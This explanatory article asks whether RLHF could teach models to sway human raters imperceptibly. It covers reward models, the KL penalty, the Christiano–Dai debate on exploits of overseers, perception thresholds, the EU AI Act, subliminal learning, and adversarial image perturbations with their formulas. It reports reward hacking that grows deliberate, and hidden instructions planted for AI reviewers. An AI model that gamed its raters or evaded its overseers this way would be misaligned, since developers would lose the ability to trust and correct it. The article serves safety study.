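# Could models trained on human ratings learn imperceptible ways to sway their raters?

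## How human ratings train a model, and where the worry began

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mainly on language models, the systems behind chatbots, after the models have first been trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. After this first stage, a model can continue a document fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can compare two answers and pick the better one. RLHF turns many such choices into a training signal.

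Training on human ratings is an automated search for outputs that people rate highly. If some feature of an output raises its rating without improving its quality, the model can learn to produce that feature. Some of these features, such as flattery and sheer length, are easy to see. It is harder to know whether a model could also learn features that a rater (a person whose judgments train or evaluate the model) cannot notice, or notices without realising that they change the rating.

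### From comparisons to a reward model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out the modern form of the method, using simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and chose the clip closer to a described behaviour. Each choice typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of these choices was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers had no ready-made scoring rule.

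A reinforcement learner needs a reward for everything it tries, and the systems that Christiano and colleagues had in mind needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Paying people to watch all of it would cost far too much, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which clip a person would choose, and used its predictions as the reward. People then gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

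In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps.

1. The contractors wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Models produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The contractors ranked the answers, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings.
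3. The model from step 1 then answered about 31,000 prompts for which the team had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the model to score higher. The model under training at this stage is the policy.

Developers can repeat steps 2 and 3, collecting new rankings of the improved policy's answers. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) still describes the training process in the same three steps.

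To get from choices to scores, the reward model relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. For two outputs A and B,

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers A to B, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards that the reward model assigns to the two outputs. The symbol $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The chance that the rater picks A is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when A's reward is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

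Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until this formula gives the highest possible probability to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. Choices about text are much noisier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues picked the best of four short texts themselves and agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

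The formula doesn't account for why raters choose an answer. If some small feature leads raters to pick an answer 52% of the time over an otherwise equal one, that feature adds about 0.08 to the answer's reward, whether it makes the answer clearer or works through some quirk of human attention.

### Training the policy against the reward model

With the reward model fixed, the policy trains to maximise

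$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho)$$

In this expression $x$ is a prompt from a collection $D$, and $y$ is an output that the policy $\pi$ produces in answer to it. The first term is the expected reward: the average of the reward model's score $r(x,y)$ over many prompts and outputs. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from $\rho$, the model from which training started. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over outputs that the trained policy produces, of

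$$\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}$$

where $\pi(y|x)$ and $\rho(y|x)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to output $y$ after prompt $x$. If the models are identical, the divergence is zero. Ziegler and colleagues let it reach 10 units in one experiment, which means that a typical output of the trained policy was about 22,000 times as probable as it had been under the original model. The number $\beta$ sets how heavy the charge is.

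The penalty is there for two reasons. A reward model is trained on human choices about only certain kinds of output, so its scores mean little for output very different from those. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent, because they had asked their raters to judge only style.

For any given reward model, the policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

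$$\pi_{\mathrm{opt}}(y|x) \propto \rho(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

That is, the best policy multiplies the original model's probability for each output by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong one in the policy. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training and differ only in the feature that wins 52% of comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising news articles, the best policy gives the favoured answer about 69% of the time. With $\beta$ at 0.03, their value for summarising Reddit posts, it does so about 94% of the time. These percentages are only an illustration, because Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards before applying the penalty, their policies fell well short of the optimum unless training ran for longer than usual, and a reward model would first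 have to learn such a slight preference from very noisy data. Whatever the exact percentages, a weaker penalty means more amplification.

### Contractors, reward models and live users

A developer could skip the reward model and use each human rating as the reward. Besides cost, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites instability and the amount of feedback required as reasons developers seldom do this. Other methods train the policy on a stored set of human comparisons without a separate reward model, but the human choices still define what counts as better.

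When a reward model scores a policy's output in place of a person, the policy can get an undeserved high score in two ways. The reward model may have its own flaw and give a high score to text that any person would reject. Or the raters may have the flaw, and the reward model may have learned it from their ratings. The training sways people only in the second case. The usual fix, gathering fresh comparisons throughout training, works only in the first. Christiano and colleagues found that it kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, because raters saw the strange new behaviour and marked it down. If the raters themselves favour the flawed behaviour, fresh comparisons reinforce it.

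Ouyang and colleagues showed outputs to raters who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred the trained model to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did, so the training had not merely fitted the habits of 40 individuals. A real improvement in quality would produce this result and surely explains most of it, but training that fitted a quirk shared by nearly everyone would produce the same result.

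Live feedback comes from the people who use a product, for example when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer. Ouyang and colleagues took many of their prompts from customers but had contractors do the rating. A contractor follows written instructions, usually rates answers to somebody else's question, and can be audited by the developer, whereas a user has no instructions, has a personal stake in the answer, and may click because it was pleasant to read. Live feedback is also cheap and plentiful, and the volume makes faint patterns in people's choices easier to pick up.

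By 2026 human ratings are one source of reward among several. For code and mathematics, developers can reward a model automatically when a program passes its tests or a final answer is correct. For much else they use AI judges, which are language models that grade outputs against written criteria. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* examined such judges in 2023, and one priority of *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, is to test oversight methods that scale beyond direct human evaluation. Developers still use human ratings where no automatic check exists, as with tone, tact or the usefulness of advice. Human ratings also influence training indirectly, because developers commonly train AI judges on them or check the judges against them, and a judge that agrees closely with people may share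 their weaknesses. Leading developers seldom publish how much of their training relies on each source.

### Selection without intent

The score is the only information about quality that reaches the training algorithm. The algorithm makes outputs with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable, and repeats this many thousands of times. Any trait that raises scores therefore becomes more common, provided the model already produces it sometimes. This can happen even if the model has no plan to influence anyone and no representation of the rater. Similarly, an animal breeder who selects for one trait also gets whatever traits happen to come with it.

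Ziegler and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human judgments to write summaries, and it learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Nothing in the model's design called for copying. Raters nevertheless preferred its summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on the Reddit posts and 84% to 16% on the news. Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. Copied sentences are nearly always accurate, and the instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. Some raters may also have used copying as a quick test of accuracy so they could work faster. Either way, training fitted the model to a habit of the raters that the researchers had not known about. Anyone who compared a summary with its source could see the copying, so the case shows this effect only for a visible feature.

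More recent models can also pursue a high score on purpose. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that older systems found undesired ways of scoring well through random exploration, while newer ones often reason about how their work will be evaluated and act on that reasoning. Such deliberate gaming may leave traces in the model's written reasoning, but blind selection leaves none because it involves no reasoning about the rater.

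### Where the worry came from

Paul Christiano raised the worry in October 2016, eight months before the paper, with him as first author, that showed the method working on Atari games and simulated robots. He wrote that human judgment will go surprisingly wrong on many inputs, perhaps because of trickery, threats, a bug in the software that collects the judgment, or something much stranger. He drew on computer security, where complicated systems usually turn out to have many vulnerabilities. He argued that anyone who optimises hard for a person's approval will probably end up at inputs which that person judges unreasonably. A system trained to imitate human judgment, such as a reward model, would inherit the same weak points.

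Christiano also proposed measuring the danger by how hard it is to find an input that causes bad judgment, which he thought more meaningful than how often a random input does so. An evaluator might judge practically every ordinary input correctly and still be unsafe as the target of a large search, because the search can reach inputs that ordinary life doesn't present. But if finding a bad input is exponentially difficult, nobody will run into one in practice. His most extreme illustration was a hypothetical "magic phrase", a few harmless-looking words that make an evaluator fail whenever it reads them. He had no evidence that such phrases exist for people. His remedy was to break inputs up so that no single evaluator sees the whole.

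He also saw some hope in supervision. An overseer who is smarter than the model and can follow its thinking can watch an attack take shape and prepare for it. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and long-standing participant in online debates about AI safety, replied that this fails when the attack comes from the training process. A model might be thinking about some unrelated topic in a way that happens to lead to an output that triggers a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. It thinks this way because doing so earned high reward in the past, and an overseer who read all its thoughts would find nothing in them about overseers.

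Another researcher in the exchange thought the concern was real but expected it to be manageable. The researcher argued that training changes a model slowly and in small steps, so an overseer could inspect successive versions, catch an exploit as it developed, and go back to an earlier version. Dai answered that a crude process with enough computing power can search harder than the model does and will eventually find each exploit. He also doubted that future training methods would always move in small steps. The central question is whether a half-developed exploit looks wrong to the overseer. The researcher who proposed the inspections conceded that they would fail if the overseer were too easily exploited, for example if training could reach the exploit without first producing anything that looked unacceptable.

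Dai also drew a broader analogy with the adversarial examples already known in image recognition, where small, calculated changes to an input cause a network to make confident mistakes. He saw no reason to think that human values lack an equivalent, and suggested that an AI sincerely trying to find out what people like best could in effect be searching for one. A critic objected that people, unlike those networks, can stop and reason explicitly, and so should often notice that something is wrong. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other. He thought this was often enough to protect people from manipulation by other people, but unlikely to protect them against much stronger optimisation.

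All of these arguments relied on analogy. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher, added experimental evidence in a short 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*. He said targeted manipulation of people was one of his largest medium-term fears about AI. He described losing two hours at a time to scrolling through Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges other people's posts, and said he "wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for his particular brain. He then presented results in which subtle image changes, computed to fool machines, also shifted people's choices by a few percentage points. He concluded that people should worry more about stimuli built to manipulate them.

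His experiment differs considerably from training a chatbot on ratings. A researcher computes such an image from the internal calculations of the networks it is meant to fool, and hopes the effect carries over to people. RLHF uses only the rater's choice between two outputs, with no access to what happens in the rater's brain.

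## What counts as an imperceptible influence on a rater

A rating doesn't record what caused it. When an answer gets a better rating than it deserves, the rater may have reacted to something they could not perceive, reacted to something they perceived without realising that it affected their rating, or missed a mistake. Training reinforces the answer in all three cases, but each case takes different evidence to establish and needs a different remedy.

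### Unnoticed stimuli, unnoticed influences and undetected errors

An *unnoticed stimulus* is a feature of an output that the rater cannot detect, even when asked to look for it. A faint pattern spread across an image could be one. To test for it, an experimenter shows the rater pairs of outputs that differ only in this feature and asks which output contains it. The feature counts as an unnoticed stimulus if the rater does no better than guessing and the feature still shifts the ratings.

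An *unnoticed influence* is a feature that the rater can perceive but does not know is changing the rating. For example, a rater might favour confidently worded answers but sincerely say they chose each one for its accuracy. An experimenter can test for this by varying only the wording, checking whether the ratings change, and asking the rater for reasons.

An *undetected error* is a flaw that the rater could in principle find but misses, so the rating is too high. For example, a rater with five minutes may approve a program whose bug would take an hour to find. This can happen without anything in the program swaying the rater. If the rater lowers the rating when given more time, a hint or a better tool, the flaw was an undetected error.

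Strictly speaking, only the unnoticed stimulus is imperceptible, because with an unnoticed influence the rater perceives the feature but misses its effect. A rater who learns about an unnoticed influence can at least try to discount it, but a warning about an unnoticed stimulus is nearly useless to a rater who can't tell which outputs contain it. An unnoticed influence can also produce an undetected error, as when a fluent style leads a rater to check the facts less carefully.

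### Detection is a matter of degree

People's ability to detect a pattern declines gradually as it gets fainter, with no sharp line between visible and invisible. They might pick it out 95% of the time, then 80%, then 60%. Psychologists often measure this with a two-alternative forced choice, a test in which a person must pick one of two options, so guessing is right 50% of the time. A common convention sets the threshold at the strength where people are right 75% of the time, so people can still detect a stimulus below the threshold fairly often.

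A better measure is the sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each look gives a person some amount of evidence that the feature is there, and that this amount varies randomly from look to look, following a bell curve. When the feature really is present, the whole curve shifts upwards. The size of the shift, in standard deviations, is d′. An experimenter can estimate it from two proportions:

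$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of altered outputs that the person calls altered, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered outputs that the person calls altered. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0.

Suppose a rater looks at 100 altered and 100 unaltered images, one at a time, and says "altered" for 69 of the altered images and 31 of the unaltered ones. Then $z(0.69)$ is about 0.5, $z(0.31)$ is about −0.5, and d′ is about 1. A more cautious rater says "altered" only when fairly sure, which happens for 31 of the altered images and 7 of the unaltered ones. This rater misses more than two thirds of the altered images, but $z(0.31) - z(0.07)$ is again about 1. The two raters are equally sensitive and differ only in how much evidence they need before saying "altered". In a forced choice between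 an altered and an unaltered image, where caution plays no part, a d′ of 1 should give 76% correct answers, a d′ of 0.5 should give 64%, and a d′ of 0 gives 50%.

Researchers therefore distinguish two thresholds. Below the *objective threshold*, a person performs at chance (a d′ of zero), and below the *subjective threshold*, a person reports seeing nothing. The subjective threshold is usually higher, so people often say that they saw nothing and then guess better than chance. Psychologists have long disputed how best to measure awareness. The definition of an unnoticed stimulus uses the objective threshold because it applies to a rater who is actively looking. Raters at work are not looking for faint patterns, so they would not comment on a feature between the two thresholds, although a developer could discover it by asking them to search for it. It's best to treat such a feature as an unnoticed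 influence that is hard to see.

Showing that raters detect a change no better than chance takes a lot of data. A rater who gets 52 out of 100 right may well be guessing. An experimenter needs about 4,900 trials to have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 52% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Yet under a weak KL penalty, training could in theory turn even a 52% preference into a strong habit. So if a small experiment reports that raters "could not see" a change, they may still have been detecting it about as well as it swayed them. A fair test has to measure detection as precisely as it measures the effect on ratings.

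A definition of imperceptible influence can't require that the rater receive no information about the feature. If a feature shifts a rater's choices, it must have affected the rater's nervous system. A rater who somehow knew that altered images feel slightly more appealing could use that feeling to guess which ones are altered, and would beat chance by about as much as the feature shifts choices. The definition can only require that a rater who looks for the feature fails to use this information to tell correctly whether it is present.

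### Hard cases

A pixel pattern is the clearest candidate for an unnoticed stimulus if it changes ratings and nobody can pick it out with the naked eye, under viewing conditions at least as good as those of the rating job. Tools have to be excluded because a program that compares two image files will find any difference, and a person with a magnifier may find many.

Researchers who alter images usually cap the size of the change rather than its visibility. This cap, called a perturbation budget, limits a *norm*, which is a single number for the size of the whole change. A norm can be a poor guide to what people see. The L2 norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In a black greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with brightness running from 0 for black to 255 for white, turning one pixel white gives an L2 norm of 255. Making every pixel one level brighter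 gives 1,000, but nobody will see the brightening, while someone who searches the image can find the white dot. The L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one pixel, correctly ranks the white dot as the larger change. But it gives the same value to a shift of eight levels in a photograph of gravel, where the shift can be invisible, and across part of a clear sky, where it can show up as an edge. A visible change with a small norm is therefore not an unnoticed stimulus, though it may be an unnoticed influence if the rater sees it and thinks nothing of it.

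A preference for longer answers cannot involve an unnoticed stimulus, because anyone can see that one answer is longer than another. It can involve an unnoticed influence, if a rater believes they are rewarding thoroughness but would pick the longer answer even if the extra text were padding. If a rater wants more detail and knows it, nothing has gone wrong. If the extra paragraphs contain mistakes that the rater doesn't catch, there is also an undetected error. Because the same feature can belong to different categories for different raters, no list of suspicious features could replace tests on raters.

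Flattery is similar, except that a rater may recognise that an answer is flattering, disapprove, and still give it a slightly higher mark. If they know that the flattery has raised the mark, none of the three definitions applies, because they are aware of the influence. If they wrongly believe they have corrected for the flattery, it is an unnoticed influence again.

Some text characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space, which is a real character in a file but takes up no room on the screen. Human raters can't detect it, but it doesn't count as an imperceptible influence on them because it has no effect unless it alters the layout. It could sway an AI judge, since a language model receives it as part of its input. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys cases of a similar tactic, in which public manuscripts contain hidden instructions aimed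 at AI reviewers. A simple program can remove invisible characters before the text is rated, but no such filter exists for flattery.

### The legal definition in the EU

European law makes similar distinctions. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness". It also bans systems whose techniques are deceptive or "purposefully manipulative". The ban has applied since February 2025. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the ban's wording.

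The law applies only if someone has put a system that uses such a technique on the EU market, put it into service there, or used it. The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

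The Act does not define "subliminal", but *Recital 29*, the part of the preamble that explains the ban, describes subliminal components as sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. These are close to unnoticed stimuli. The recital also lists other techniques that people are not consciously aware of, which include unnoticed influences, and techniques that people are aware of but cannot resist. Flattery that works on a person who recognises it could fall into this last group.

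The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) defines "subliminal" more broadly than the recital does. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Under them, a technique counts if the person remains unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions and opinions. Examples include images flashed too briefly to register, speech masked by other sounds, and misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that people overlook another. Undetected errors mostly fall outside the ban. A model that incidentally produces false statements may not count as deceptive, particularly if its provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if it isn't deployed in sensitive areas such as health or elections.

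The Commission's guidelines state that the ban covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. One of their examples is a system that learns to do so because manipulative techniques can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback. Under the Act itself, an effect on behaviour is enough, even without an aim to produce it. The guidelines read the Act's word "purposefully" as covering techniques that objectively aim to control behaviour, whether or not a human intended it. In the article, the word describes manipulative techniques, not subliminal ones.

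Several limits still make a case against such a product unlikely. The harm must be significant, and it must be physical, psychological, financial or economic. A contractor who picks the worse of two summaries has suffered no such harm. The guidelines even allow a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because temporary discomfort is not significant harm. They would, however, ban a well-being chatbot that led users into dangerous over-exercise, whether or not its provider intended this. Research and testing before release also fall outside the Act, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act therefore would not apply to the contractors' rating sessions in the laboratory, but it could apply once a released model used what it had learned from its raters to influence the public.

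Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is also exempt, provided that the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Much would depend on what the provider could have foreseen. A company might argue that nobody could foresee an imperceptible technique, though that is harder to argue now that official guidelines have named this route. A regulator must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the harm, which would be difficult because the victim and the developer may both be unaware of the technique. About a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement under Article 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

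### "Subliminal learning" happens between models

AI researchers also use the word "subliminal" for a different effect, *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that appears unrelated to it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) describe the standard demonstration in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers, and the student becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model.

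Nobody reading the numbers would see a connection to cats, but the information is there. Hu and colleagues built a method that searches for the instruction most likely to make the original model produce a given set of numbers. In 18 of 20 attempts across datasets for four animals, the instruction it found named the right animal.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether a judge model could pass a trait to a student model through scores alone, without the student seeing any of the judge's text. This set-up looks much more like RLHF. The student writes eight attempts at each prompt, the judge gives each attempt one number, and training makes the student more likely to produce the attempts that scored above their group's average. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had made fond of one animal, by instruction or by extra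 training. The student wrote only lists of invented syllables or of numbers such as 4.27, under rules that kept out the animals' names. The judge scored each list by how probable it found that list.

Kim and Choi trained every student twice from the same starting point, with judges that preferred different animals, and measured the gap between the two runs. They tested all 48 combinations of two small student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student too rarely wrote valid lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by more than chance could plausibly explain. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the odds between the two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' freely sampled answers barely moved.

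To check the cause, Kim and Choi took two combinations in which the judge's preference had passed to the student and replaced the judge's score with the average of both judges' scores. This removed only the difference between the judges, a few per cent of the variation in reward. The students changed as much overall as before, but the preference no longer passed to them. When the judges liked harsh or rude answers, one of the two student models shifted its description of its own manner in the same direction, by up to about one percentage point on the clearest measure.

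None of this concerns human perception, despite the shared vocabulary. No person took part as a rater, and the judge influenced the student, whereas the worry about RLHF is that a policy learns to sway its judge. The effect also depended on the judge running on the same model as the student, a relationship no human rater has with a model. When the judge ran on a different model, its scores still showed traces of its favourite animal, but they favoured other lists, and Kim and Choi could not establish transfer in any single combination of models. They attribute the effect to an accidental match between the judge's incidental preferences and the way the student's parameters respond to training.

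The result bears on whether training can pick up a faint pattern, because a component that made up a few per cent of the reward measurably changed the student within 80 training steps. However, the judge was a program that applied the same preference to every list, while people disagree with one another and with themselves.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that RLHF could teach a model to sway its raters imperceptibly depends on five premises, all of which must hold. They are hardest to defend for unnoticed stimuli and easier to defend for unnoticed influences, since few people could list everything that affects their judgment. Undetected errors need only a weaker argument without the first premise, because limited time and knowledge are enough for raters to miss errors.

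1. **Things that people do not notice can sway them.** For an unnoticed stimulus, this means that choices shift while detection stays at chance. For an unnoticed influence, it means that choices shift and people do not recognise the reason.

2. **The sway reaches ratings of quality.** A faint stimulus might tip a snap decision about which of two blurry pictures looks more like a cat, and still have no effect on a person who spends several minutes deciding which of two essays is better argued. Raters often have to apply written criteria, which gives them more chances to override a first impression. On the other hand, many comparisons are close, and a slight push matters most when a rater has no strong reason to choose either way.

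3. **Training can find it.** The policy must already produce the feature now and then, and the effect must be large enough, or the ratings numerous enough, to stand out from the noise of human disagreement. The kind of output matters here too. An image generator can adjust millions of pixel values by tiny amounts, while a chatbot can only choose among words, and people can read every one of them.

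4. **Training would reinforce it even though there are easier, visible ways to raise ratings.** Flattery, length and real improvements in quality probably have much larger effects, so they should dominate what the policy learns. A sceptic can add that a policy under a KL penalty has a limited allowance for change and will spend it where the reward is greatest. But training does not have to choose one method. It adjusts all of a model's parameters at once, and a feature with a small effect can grow alongside features with large ones. If developers then penalise the visible tricks, the ones that they can't see make up more of what is left.

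5. **Ordinary safeguards would not remove it.** Fresh comparisons and inspections of successive versions both depend on people who may share the weakness. A safeguard need not identify the trick in order to stop it, though. The KL penalty limits how far every feature can grow, visible or not, and a filter that rewrites or compresses outputs before raters see them could destroy a delicate pattern that nobody had ever found. This premise is therefore a claim about particular rating pipelines, and it can be true of one company's and false of another's.

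## Image changes made to fool machines, and what they do to people

The first premise, that things people do not notice can sway them, is easiest to test with images. Machine-learning researchers have long computed adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image that push a neural network towards a chosen wrong answer. A network may classify a slightly altered photograph of a bear as a truck, although people still see a bear. From 2018 onwards, several teams showed these kinds of images to people and found that their answers shifted in the same direction as the network's, by about two percentage points when the changes were very faint and by far more when the changes were large.

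### Computing a perturbation

An image classifier is a network that takes in the red, green and blue values of every pixel, each between 0 and 255, and gives a probability for every kind of object it has learned. Making one pixel slightly redder changes these probabilities by a tiny amount. A computer can calculate the size and direction of the change for all the colour values at once, and this list of slopes is called the gradient. For a photograph of an omelette, the gradient shows whether to raise or lower each value to make "cat" more probable.

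Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, built their images by repeating one step many times:

$$X_i = \mathrm{clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big( X_{i-1} + \alpha \; \mathrm{sgn}\big( \nabla_X \log P(y \mid X_{i-1}) \big) \Big)$$

Here $X$ is the original image, $X_i$ is the image after $i$ steps, and $P(y \mid X_{i-1})$ is the probability that the network gives to the target class $y$, such as "cat". $\nabla_X$ is the gradient, and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only its sign, so every colour value moves up or down by the same small amount $\alpha$. Clipping then keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original. This limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget in the L-infinity norm, so a budget of 2 means no colour value changes by more than 2 levels out of 255.

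Such small changes can work because there are so many of them. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values. In a random pattern of +2s and −2s, some changes push the network towards "cat" and others push it away, so they mostly cancel. In a computed pattern, they all push the same way. If every value mattered equally and the effects simply added up, the computed pattern would move the network's score about 440 times as far as a typical random pattern of the same size (roughly the square root of 196,608). Real networks are more complicated, but this explains why random noise is a poor guide to what a computed change can do.

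Veerabadran and colleagues wanted changes that would also work on people. They attacked six networks at once (ten in their first experiment) by averaging the networks' raw scores, which tends to wash out the quirks of any single one. They merged the classifier's fine categories into familiar ones, for example 120 breeds into "dog". They also randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the image at every step, and looked for the altered image $X'$ that did best on average:

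$$\max_{X'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[ \log P(y \mid t(X')) \big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X' - X \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$$

Here $t$ is a random transformation that rotates the image by up to 30 degrees, shrinks it to as little as half size, and shifts it by up to a quarter of the image's width. People sit at different distances from different screens, so a pattern that depended on exact alignment would fail for most of them.

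### Why the effect might carry over to people

Nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. The researchers relied instead on transfer, which means that a perturbation computed against one system also affects another. (Training on ratings has no gradient through the rater either, and would have to find such changes from people's choices alone, which takes far more data.)

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) gave several reasons to expect that perturbations made to fool machines would transfer to people. Perturbations often carry over between networks with different designs and training data, and even from a neural network to a decision tree, which works quite differently. A perturbation that fools five networks is more likely to fool a sixth. The ones that transfer best also tend to look meaningful.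 When other researchers altered a picture of a cat so that networks would take it for a computer from many angles, the cat developed features that looked like parts of a computer. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) describes a more systematic study, which found features in perturbations that people can recognise. Once isolated, these features fooled networks better than other parts of the perturbation did, even where they covered less of the image.

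There are also reasons to doubt that images made to fool a network would affect people. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues used process an image in a single forward pass, whereas the visual cortex has many more feedback connections than forward ones. The eye also sees sharply only near the centre of its gaze, and people look around a scene. Veerabadran and colleagues mention a theoretical argument that any classifier that makes mistakes on noisy images must also have adversarial examples. People do make such mistakes, so they probably have adversarial examples too, but not necessarily the same ones as a network.

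### Glimpses lasting a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues ran the first thorough test, which Veerabadran and colleagues later republished as their Experiment 1. Sohl-Dickstein, who warned about such images in a 2023 talk, co-wrote both papers. The 38 participants sat in a dimmed room and saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of high-contrast noise that cut short further processing. They then pressed a button to choose between two options, such as cat and dog. The budget was 32, which the researchers chose to be large enough to notice on the screen but judged too small to change what a person with unlimited time would call the picture.

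Almost any clutter makes a picture harder to recognise, so more mistakes on altered images would have proved little on their own. The researchers therefore added a control in which they flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped pattern has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the answers of networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the unflipped pattern fooled those networks more than half the time. People's error rate was also between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the unflipped pattern.

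In another condition, neither answer offered was correct. A person might see an aeroplane that the researchers had altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. Poor image quality can't explain a preference for "dog" in this case. With a budget of 40, people picked the targeted option more than half the time in all three groups of images, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes.

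Veerabadran and colleagues point out a weakness in the flipped control. A computed pattern may cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog, and the flipped pattern may miss them. When they repeated the cat and dog test online without a time limit, people still got 13.5% of the altered images wrong, against 8.9% of the controls. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may come from the pattern hiding these details. The permitted changes to the images were also much larger than is usual in attacks on networks.

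### Fainter changes and unlimited time

When people have more time and the changes are fainter, they answer according to what the photograph shows. If it clearly shows a dog, a slight push towards "cat" won't show up in the answer. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, so that its content favoured neither. Both stayed on the screen until the person chose. Each of the next three experiments had about 390 participants, recruited online, and used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16.

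In Experiment 2, people saw two versions of, say, a cat photograph, one altered to look more like a cat to the networks and the other to look less like one. They had to pick the more cat-like version. The changes might influence their choices just by sharpening one version and blurring the other.

Experiment 3 used photographs of things other than cats. One version of each carried a perturbation towards "cat", and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation, so the two changes had the same size and overall statistics. A separate test showed that the first version still looked more distorted, but that people were not basing their choices on the distortion.

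Experiment 4 is the most convincing. People saw two versions of the same photograph, one perturbed towards one class, such as cat, and the other towards a second, such as truck. In some blocks of trials they chose the more cat-like image, and in others the more truck-like one. Anyone who simply preferred the sharper or cleaner version would pick it under both questions, so a difference between the answers has to come from the classes the perturbations targeted. A drawback is that the questions were rather unnatural, since people had to decide which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat.

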